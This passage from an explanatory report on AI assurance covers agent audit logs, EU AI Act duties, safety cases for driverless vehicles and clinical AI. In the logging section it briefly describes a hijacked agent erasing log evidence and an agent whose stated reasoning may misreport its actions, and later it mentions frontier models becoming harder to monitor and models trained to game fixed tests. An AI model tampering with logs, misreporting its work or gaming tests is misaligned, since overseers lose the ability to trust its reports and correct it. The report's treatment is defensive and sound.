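The reviewer can see that the records agent returned both filings and that the case agent added them together. Without steps 2 and 3, she would know only that the income was wrong.

The second column lets investigators follow a handover between agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a format in which each entry identifies the whole task, the current step, the step that called it, and both agents and their permissions. If one agent deletes a file at another's request, investigators can then trace the request to its origin. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the whole chain of delegation as it stood at each call, because the last permission in the chain does not show how the agent obtained it. The log should also include the access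 control decision, as in step 5.

Such a log is useful only if it identifies the agents correctly. An agent that logs in with the officer's password will appear in the database's records as the officer. Under the OpenID Foundation's framework, which the Singapore report discusses, an agent instead proves its own identity and its authority to act on someone's behalf. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that a website can check that they came from the agent. Agents that exist only briefly are harder to identify, and a trail can break where work passes from one organisation to another. The Singapore report makes whoever coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the trail coherent.

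Agents also create a new threat to the log, because an attacker who takes over an agent could use it to erase the evidence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. A separate system should therefore write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

The Singapore report recommends recording an agent's reasoning as well, including plans it rejected. Reviewers should be careful with this material, because the reasons a language model writes do not always match what produced its answer. If the case agent wrote that it had "checked for duplicates", its tool calls would be better evidence of whether it had.

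### What the records cost

A good record of the applicant's case contains her income, her household and the city's suspicion that she made an error. Anyone who stole the log would have this information about every applicant. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal details out of the main log where possible and storing them separately, with stricter access controls.

This arrangement also makes deletion easier. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, but the city could put only a hash of the personal details combined with a random number in the main log. It could later delete the details and the random number and leave the hash in place. Nobody could then replay the decision, so the city should keep the details at least until the deadline for appeals has passed.

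Staff lose privacy too. The 40 seconds in the record are good evidence that the official may have approved the flag without thinking, but her manager could also use the figure to rank her against her colleagues. If officials expect that, they may leave files open while they do something else, and reviewers will no longer learn anything from the figure. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers, and they want every use of the log to be open to audit. They leave the question of whether logging changes how people behave to future field experiments. Until there is better evidence, the city could report review times only by team and let investigators see an individual's times when they have a specific complaint.

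The amount of data can also make review difficult. If agents took 50 steps for each of the city's 20,000 applications a year, they would generate a million entries annually. Reviewers would need software to search and summarise them, and a poor summary could leave out an important entry. The claims in the assurance case can help the city decide which records should be easiest to find. If one claim is that officials check every flag, reviewers should be able to find what the officials saw and did without reading every database query.

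The city can also test its records before anyone complains. It could give an outsider the number of an old application and ask her to reconstruct the decision from the records alone. If she has to call the official to find out what happened, her questions will show the city what is missing from the records.

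## What must a provider be able to show under AI law?

Suppose the city with the benefits model were in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, includes systems that affect access to essential public services in this category. The company that built the model is the provider, and the city is the deployer. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, but never systems that profile people. Scoring applicants by their income and household is profiling, so the provider could not use the exemption even if its model only prepared files for officials.

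The provider would therefore have seven main duties. The table draws on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act.

| Duty | What the provider must be able to show | Example for the benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | It has looked for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from misuse, and the residual risk is acceptable | Honest applicants wait for money; officials treat every flag as final |
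| Data governance | The data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and it has examined them for bias | Past investigators mostly checked group B |
| Technical documentation | A file, written before sale and kept up to date, demonstrates compliance | Design choices, test reports, known limits |
| Logs | The system automatically records relevant events throughout its life | Scores, flags and times |
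| Human oversight | People can interpret the output, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop the system | Officials see both wage filings, not just a "high risk" banner |
| Accuracy and robustness | Accuracy is appropriate and stated in the instructions; the system copes with errors and attacks | A duplicate filing does not double an applicant's income |
| Quality management | Written procedures cover the work from design to incident reports, and staff know their responsibilities | Who may release a new version |

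Most of these duties are goals in the sense of the cliff example, and the Act does not specify the level each goal must reach. It requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a figure, and residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable" without saying who judges. In practice the provider judges first, but it must test against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand, so it could not choose a 5% limit after seeing that the audit supported one.

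The risk management duty is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If the city has too few staff to hear appeals, applicants may wait for months, but the provider could leave that risk out of its file. The duty also does not require anyone to consider whether the people affected could reasonably reject the whole project, a question the PRAISE template includes.

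Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health. The Act lets a provider use such data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Since July 2026 deployers have been allowed to do the same, so the city could compare groups A and B itself, but the new provision does not require it to.

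### The dates and the missing standards

Providers do not have to meet these duties yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the benefits model, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

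The high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system already on the market until someone significantly changes its design. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The city could therefore run its present model for more than three years before anyone had to show that it met the requirements.

Lawmakers justified the delay mainly on the grounds that neither the national authorities nor the harmonised standards were ready. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards are supposed to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into criteria an engineer can work to.

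The Commission asked for harmonised standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest were still in development, so providers have no harmonised standard for their data, their logs or the accuracy of their models.

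The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it confirmed that the standards were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Providers can now be certain when the rules start, but they may still have to comply without knowing exactly what will satisfy an inspector.

### Who checks

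Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider of most stand-alone systems carries out the conformity assessment itself. The benefits model's provider would check its own documents and quality system without outside review, then sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements.

Biometric systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd, are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or any common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. If the gap in the standards lasts until December 2027 and the Commission does not fill it with common specifications, every such provider will need a notified body. For systems meant for the police, a public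 supervisory authority does the assessment instead.

AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure for that product. If a medical device already needs a notified body, its AI is assessed at the same time. The 2026 amendment makes clear that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself force the manufacturer to use an outside body. But to avoid one, the manufacturer must have applied standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

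When a provider assesses its own system, the main outside check comes after the system is in use. A national authority can then demand the documents and logs, and the provider must show that the system complies. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a legal reference page, fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and people affected can complain to the authority and obtain an explanation of an individual decision.

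An authority that acts late may find that the logs no longer exist. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the minimum for logs under its control is six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for benefits decisions. The Act specifies the contents of a log in detail only for remote biometric identification. A provider could therefore comply without recording what the official saw on her screen, which mattered so much in the duplicate wage filing case.

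### Learned safety functions in machines

Factory machines have had a different route since the amendment. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers safety components such as a camera with a trained model that stops a robot arm when somebody comes too close. A notified body must assess these components if they use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The body can examine a sample of the product, the manufacturer's whole quality system, or each unit.

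It is unclear which components this covers. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that "self-evolving" could describe any trained model, because it evolved during training, or only a model that continues to learn in use. On the narrower reading, a camera whose model never changes after it leaves the factory might not need the outside assessment.

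The European Union has amended the AI Act to take machinery out of its high-risk requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Before the amendment, the notified body would have checked the camera against both laws. The rule requiring an outside assessment is unchanged, but until the new requirements apply, the assessor will have only the general safety requirements for machines to check against. In the meantime, manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards, once suitable ones exist.

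### Documents or an argument?

The AI Act requires documents but not an assurance case. Locherer and colleagues observe that neither the Act nor the Machinery Regulation mentions assurance cases, although the first technical standards on AI and safety require them.

A provider's technical file must already contain much of the material for an assurance case. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, any trade-offs, signed and dated test reports, and a description of why the performance metrics are appropriate. It also lists later changes to the system and a plan for monitoring it in use. It does not list an explanation of how these items together support the conclusion that the system complies.

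Suppose the provider of the benefits model tested version 3.1 in October and released version 3.2 in January. Its file contains the October test report and an accurate note of the January change. An inspector using a checklist could tick off both, but neither shows whether the October result still holds. In an assurance case, the claim that the current model flags at most 5% of sound applications would depend on a claim that the change made no difference, and an inspector could ask for evidence of that. A strict authority could demand the same evidence under the Act, because the documentation has to "demonstrate" compliance, but it would have to identify the missing step itself.

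Locherer and colleagues think an assurance argument would help both assessors and manufacturers. An assessor could examine claims one at a time without retesting the entire system. The manufacturer could attach an indicator to each claim and monitor it after the sale. For a system that detects people, an indicator might count how often the system misses the same person in consecutive frames. Five misses in a row could mean that the safety claim no longer holds, and the engineers would have to find out why. The Act already requires monitoring after sale, but such an indicator also shows which part of the argument has failed.

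They also distrust fixed lists of tests, because developers can train a model to pass them. An assessor might check a conventional sensor by testing whether it detects a black cylinder. If a developer trained a model on black cylinders until it passed every time, the result would reveal little about how well the model detects people. One remedy they suggest is for the certifying authority to make its own representative test data and keep them secret.

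The first argument for checklists is cost. Locherer and colleagues concede that small firms may struggle to pay for the tools and staff that their method needs. Lawmakers have been moving towards forms for the same reason. Under the 2026 amendment, smaller companies may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission has also drafted a template for the fundamental rights assessment that some deployers, mostly public bodies, must make before they use a high-risk system. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

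Checklists are also easier to enforce evenly. Authorities in 27 countries will apply the Act, and the amendment mentions the risk that they will interpret it differently. Two inspectors will nearly always agree on whether a file contains a signed test report, but they may well disagree on whether an argument is convincing, and a provider with a good writer could gain an unfair advantage. Decker's finding that some small firms did too much or too little under goal-based rules also favors checklists.

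This reasoning is strongest where a detailed standard exists and the product is of a familiar kind. Most of the AI Act's requirements have no such standard yet. An inspector who has ticked "test report" on a checklist must still decide whether the reported accuracy is appropriate, and without the provider's reasoning she has less information for that decision. Two inspectors could agree on every checklist item and still reach different decisions. Locherer and colleagues compared the legal texts with the features of a good argument, but did not test whether assessors who are given such an argument decide faster or better.

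Annex IV is only a minimum, so the benefits model's provider could add a few pages that state its main claims and link each to the evidence in the file. For a narrow system this would take little extra work, since the file must already contain the evidence.

### General-purpose models

For the most capable general-purpose models, EU rules come closer to requiring an argument. The Act treats these models as posing a systemic risk, meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the Union, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Their providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, to show that they meet their duties.

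A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework for its models in general and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report has to explain why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. In an assurance case, these conditions would be potential defeaters. The Code does not require a particular structure or notation, so a provider could still leave gaps in the argument from its test results to its conclusion.

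The framework must also state who at the company oversees the risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance about it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and offers a detailed checklist. A checklist works well here because an outsider can easily verify whether a company has assigned someone a responsibility. It would be harder to write one for judging whether a model's risks are acceptable.

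Following the Code carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, because authorities do not presume that a signatory complies. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model, order a provider to withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For those systems, AI Office officials can enter business premises, copy records and order the company to preserve documents.

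After safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission began by asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk's summary of an article in the news outlet Rapporteur. It also asked how they had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible questions to ask about a safety argument after an accident. For example, if a company's report relied on being able to monitor its model, evidence that monitoring is getting harder would weaken the report's conclusion even if nobody had yet been hurt.

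The Commission still depends heavily on what the companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power and evaluation results. Even a well-structured argument can rest on false test results, so the EU would still need this capacity.

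California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

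A developer in California is thus bound by a document it wrote itself, like the offshore operators that Wilkinson describes. Unlike them, it does not need an official to accept the document before it releases its model. Outsiders can read and criticise the published version, but the developer may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger public safety. These redactions can include the evidence a critic would most want to check.

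## How do safety cases decide whether driverless vehicles may operate?

New global rules for driverless vehicles require the safety argument itself, rather than the documents that the EU's AI Act requires from providers. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, voted for the rules, the first of their kind, on 24 June 2026. They cover systems that do all the driving within a defined operating context. These range from cars that drive themselves on motorways but may hand control back to their owners to taxis with no driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the drafts, explains that manufacturers must show the system is at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver".

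UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists what a manufacturer needs:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks, which auditors check throughout the life of the product;
- credible tests, in simulation, on tracks and on real roads;
- a demonstration that the system poses no unreasonable risk, which takes the form of a safety case;
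- monitoring of the vehicles in service, with reports to the authorities;
- a recorder in each vehicle that stores safety-relevant data.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its taxi gives way to cyclists at junctions in the rain. Most of its evidence will come from simulation, because heavy rain and a careless cyclist rarely coincide on a test track. The manufacturer must therefore show that its simulated rain affects the sensors as real rain does. The authority can examine the simulator, ask for a demonstration or require more tests. Once the taxis are in service, a series of near misses with cyclists would count against the claim, and the taxis' recorders would help investigators find out why they happened.

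### Two agreements, two kinds of legal force

The Forum adopted the same technical requirements twice, because its members belong to two treaties.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea | US, China, Canada |
| Legal force | Binding on countries that apply it | A template that each country decides how to put into its own law |
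| Who reviews the safety case | The authority that approves vehicle types before sale | An assessor whom each country designates |
| Approval valid abroad | Yes, in the other countries that apply it | No |

No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, and it will be considered adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It would then take effect immediately, at the end of January 2027. At least 13 of the 62 parties would have to object to block it. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the parties that took part in the June vote were unanimous, so this is unlikely.

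The other instrument has no such date. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party should begin a national process to adopt some or all of the text, or state in writing why it cannot. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that by law must be objective. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley therefore predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA has begun to revise its voluntary guidance instead, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the drafters' papers, lists the safety case among the guidance's possible chapters. China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

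### Why the rules contain no pass mark

Neither instrument sets a maximum crash rate or a minimum test score. Sidley found requirements such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the Forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests.

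One reason for not setting a single figure is that the vehicles differ so much. A shuttle in a pedestrian area and a lorry on a motorway have little in common that one number could measure. Sidley adds that without a single figure, countries can fit the rules to their own legal systems. Developers would also be tempted to train their models to pass a fixed test, a problem that Locherer and colleagues illustrate with the black cylinder.

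The safety of a competent and careful driver is also hard to measure. Ordinary crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Careful drivers presumably crash less, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much less. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most cars sold in the United States, told NHTSA that a measurable benchmark was still "an active area of research".

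The manufacturer therefore has to define the careful driver itself and defend the definition. The drafters have written guidance to help, which creates no new obligations. It could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Under wording the drafters discussed in July, the manufacturer should explain how it determined what a careful driver would do and how it allowed for national differences. It may compare the system with a model of a driver, judge the system's behaviour directly, or do both, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that no approach is presumed better. If it uses statistics on real drivers, it has to select and interpret them properly. Another proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, says that the examples are not compulsory. Each safety case must suit its own system and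 operating context, and authorities should assess it on its merits.

This freedom means that two authorities could accept different definitions of a careful driver. Under the 1958 Agreement, a country with a strict authority would still have to admit a car that a lenient authority had approved.

The Alliance supported the vote but objected that the standard "lacks objective measurement criteria". It argued that rules about a company's procedures set no minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the judgement of the people involved, and that outside review does not solve this. It wants measurable criteria for particular scenarios. In the same letter, it complained that the rules on simulation are too detailed because they cover even the qualifications of individual staff. The carmakers would therefore like a clear target and more freedom in how to reach it, which is a coherent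 position but still requires somebody to choose the target.

The European Union has come closest to naming an acceptable level of risk. Its Regulation 2022/1426, the first European framework for approving automated driving systems, suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take about 30 million hours without a death. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) describes the acceptance criteria as a minor weakness of the Regulation because it is unclear how manufacturers should handle anything beyond net accident figures. For example, a system could reduce total deaths while killing more cyclists, and the net figure would not show the increase.

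Britain faces the same difficulty. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to judge whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. The draft principles include obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK, a transport technology trade body, calls the draft a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asks for objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to inform technical approval in Britain, while the Act adds its own authorisation, licensing and monitoring.

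UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes it as closing a gap that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave for self-driving vehicles. The standard requires a safety case that covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes. It lists many topics that the case should address, so that an assessor can ask why one is missing, but it sets no pass mark.

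### How many miles would settle the matter?

A pass mark for deaths would also be impossible to test before launch. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule, a fleet would need about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the fleet was 20% better, if it really was, would take about 11 billion miles, or five centuries for the same hundred cars.

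By the end of September 2025, Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel. At least two people had died in crashes that involved a Waymo car, although in both cases other traffic ran into it. Waymo's fleet has grown since, so its total has very likely passed the 275 million miles that the calculation requires if there are no deaths. With two deaths, it requires about 580 million. That is a harsh test, because the national rate counts each death once even if several vehicles were involved. Still, Waymo's record on deaths did not yet settle the matter in 2025.

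Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement for injuries at 3.9 million injury-free miles. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared crash rates over 56.7 million Waymo miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse (95% interval, 39% to 99%). At 127 million miles, Waymo reported a 91% reduction.

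Human crash rates are hard to estimate because people do not report every crash to the police, a problem that insurance claims partly avoid. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo was involved in both comparisons, but they use different data and both show that its cars injure far fewer people. Both cover mostly city streets in places with little snow, so they would be weak evidence for a winter service in Minneapolis.

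All these results came after Waymo had put its cars on the road, so the company needed an argument based on other evidence to decide whether to launch.

### Waymo's safety case

Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but not the full case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) sets out the top claim, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in three layers, which are the vehicle's architecture, its behaviour and the operation of the service. For example, a failing sensor is an architectural hazard, misjudging a cyclist's speed is a behavioural hazard, and a passenger leaving a door open in traffic is an operational hazard.

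Waymo sets acceptance criteria for each hazard, and indicators that show whether the system meets them. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes two further checks. Waymo first defines the minimum the criteria must cover and checks for gaps. Reviewers then carry out a "case credibility assessment" to judge whether the arguments are sound and whether each criterion and its target are reasonable. Waymo treats the results as predictions until the cars are in service. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that monitoring then shows whether the cars meet the metrics on which managers based their approval.

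In 2025 Favarò and colleagues listed twelve acceptance criteria for releasing new software, including predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and behaviour towards vulnerable road users. Another is collision avoidance, the criterion Waymo has described in most detail. Its testers create emergencies, such as a car pulling out of a side street, and compare the Waymo system with NIEON, a computer model of a human driver. The modelled driver is never drunk or drowsy and always has their eyes on the conflict, which makes the comparison more demanding than one with the average motorist.

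To pass, the system must do about as well as the NIEON driver model or better. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) applies this criterion separately to groups of scenarios and groups of road users, so good results with cars cannot make up for bad results with pedestrians. The paper acknowledges that the test is only as good as the driver model, the grouping and the choice of scenarios.

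In a related study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated each system in the place of the driver who had to react. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75%. This supports the claim that Waymo's system responds well to other people's mistakes, but it is poor evidence about the system's own mistakes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, about twenty times in Austin alone by the school district's count. No child was hurt, so the problem did not show up in the crash statistics.

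Waymo announced in November 2025 that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had audited its safety case programme. Such an audit can show that the company follows its own method and that the method is sound. Outsiders cannot examine the evidence for a particular release, and Waymo chose and paid the auditor. Under No. 185, the approval authority would review the safety case itself.

### What the regulators did not see at Cruise

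Such a review depends on what the company tells the authority. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

The software mistook a frontal collision for a side collision and pulled the vehicle over. Its designers had chosen this response to reduce danger after a minor crash, but in this case it caused further injuries.

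Cruise staff met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that Cruise had shown video only up to the car's first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's utilities commission suspended Cruise's permit for driverless passenger service the same day.

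Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm it hired concluded that staff had meant to play all of it, but a poor internet connection might have kept officials from seeing the end. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew of it. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

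The UN rules address both failures to some extent. According to the Alliance, the draft required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed otherwise, which would have prohibited the Cruise manoeuvre. The Alliance objected that help may take a long time to arrive in much of the United States. The recorder must store its data in a standard format and resist tampering, so an authority can request the data instead of relying on a video call, but only if it knows there is something to ask about.

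### A laboratory on the road

Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the whole approach leaves the main question open. He studied the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 and added a fourth kind of opacity to Burrell's three, which Cobbe and colleagues also use. This fourth kind comes from behaviour that emerges only when a system operates in an open physical environment. An inspector could read all the code and still not know what the car will do at a crowded junction.

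In his account, the Regulation deals with opacity by limiting where the cars may drive and by testing the whole system's behaviour in scenarios, without inspecting each mechanism. It also relies on road tests and surveillance after sale, so testing continues after approval and uncertainty remains. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology while the cars are on the market, and the public become subjects of an experiment in "a continuously extended laboratory".

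The regulators concede much of this. The preamble to the Regulation, on EUR-Lex, cites the systems' complexity as the reason for supplementing tests with the manufacturer's documentation. It also requires a safety management system. The Straits Times reported that Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the new rules, insisted the agreement was "not a compromise on safety". *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

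Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic supports the regulators on one point, that no laboratory could remove the uncertainty about rare deaths. Regulators can realistically either keep the cars off the road or start with a few, under limits, with somebody ready to stop them. Waymo's injury record suggests that a ban would also have led to people being hurt. But this does not answer Eriksson's complaint about the public's role. The woman in San Francisco had not agreed to take part in a trial, and she gained nothing from it. An authority that consents on behalf of pedestrians owes it to them, at the least, to begin with small steps and to suspend operations quickly when the evidence becomes unfavorable.

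The drafters also have work left to do. Britain has pointed out that No. 185 includes some requirements without providing a way to assess them. Japan has raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Engineers can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and after a crash they may be unable to reproduce what it did. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for draft amendments, two years after the first cars could be approved under the present text.

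## How have medicine and nuclear power applied the method to AI?

Medicine began by applying the method to a conventional machine, the infusion pump, which delivers a drug or fluid into a patient's body at a set rate. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, write that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps between 2005 and 2009. The agency wanted to prevent such problems instead of reacting to them, so its 2014 guidance asked pump makers for an assurance case.

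Suppose an infusion pump sometimes registers one press of the zero key twice, so a nurse who enters 10 millilitres an hour gets 100. Tests of the motor and battery would not reveal this fault. To argue that the pump is safe, its maker would have to identify wrong entries as a hazard, explain what prevents them, such as an upper limit on the rate for each drug, and show that the safeguard works when nurses use the pump.

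The FDA had no experience with assurance cases, so it asked for them only for infusion pumps. When Sujan and colleagues wrote, the agency had published no figures on whether incidents had fallen. Even a fall would have been hard to attribute to the assurance cases, because the request was part of a wider initiative to improve the pumps.

### Two safety cases for one product

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) began by applying the method to software. A 2004 report found that the programme to computerise the NHS had no formal risk assessment and no system for managing clinical safety. Officials then borrowed the safety case from the defence industry. Since 2009 the NHS has had two standards, DCB0129 for makers of health IT and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other care organisations that use it.

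A maker must manage clinical risks in proportion to the danger, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report as the documents a supplier submits for assessment. NHS England's safety group reviews them before authorising release. The hospital then assesses the risks of using the product on its own wards.

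An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, shows why both are necessary. Suppose the maker has good evidence that one draft in 200 contains a dangerous error, such as listing a drug that the patient has stopped taking. The hospital relies on doctors to correct the drafts before signing them. If they catch 90% of the dangerous errors, one will remain in every 2,000 signed notes. A hospital with 1,000 consultations a day would have one every two days. If the doctors come to trust the scribe and catch only half, there will be five every two days. The maker's figure would still be correct, so the hospital would discover the increase only if it kept checking signed notes.

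The maker of a tool for finding tumours on chest X-rays can report how many it finds in test images. The hospital has to show that its scanners and patients resemble those in the test, that a radiologist will see an urgent result in time, and that staff can cope when the tool is unavailable.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address AI, including the "ambient voice" technology behind scribes. In 11 focus groups in 2025, makers, care providers and safety officers wanted the standards to remain mandatory, with stricter requirements for riskier products. They also thought current compliance checks were too weak, which means a hospital could write a poor safety case, or none, without anyone noticing.

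Health bodies need only "have regard to" the 2018 versions of the standards, although NHS England's guide for adopters, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, describes compliance as "legally required". Since July 2025 the law has allowed for standards with which health bodies must comply, and since February 2026 it has allowed this duty to cover IT suppliers too. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions of the standards. The public consultation on the revisions closed in September 2026.

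### A model that recommends sepsis treatment

Neither NHS standard explains how to argue that a trained model is safe. *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), from a team led by the University of York, works through the example of a model that recommends doses for treating sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The model learned from the records of past intensive care patients which doses tended to lead to better outcomes.

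The team first mapped how doctors and nurses would use the recommendations, then looked for ways this could harm a patient. One major hazard was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, which could make a patient's blood pressure surge or collapse. The team turned this hazard into a safety requirement that the model avoid recommending such changes. Accuracy alone would not have ensured this, because a model can choose a reasonable dose at each step and still change the dose too abruptly between steps. The team redesigned the model to meet the requirement, tested it on patient records and put the results into a safety case.

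The argument covers patient safety as a whole, but the detailed evidence concerns only this hazard. A model that never changes the dose sharply could still raise it in small steps until it is far too high. It could also respond too slowly to a patient who suddenly gets worse and needs a large change. In addition, records show only what happened to patients under their doctors' decisions, not what would have happened under the model's. Before relying on the model, a hospital would need evidence on all of this and on whether tired doctors notice a bad recommendation.

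### Should hospitals write safety cases at all?
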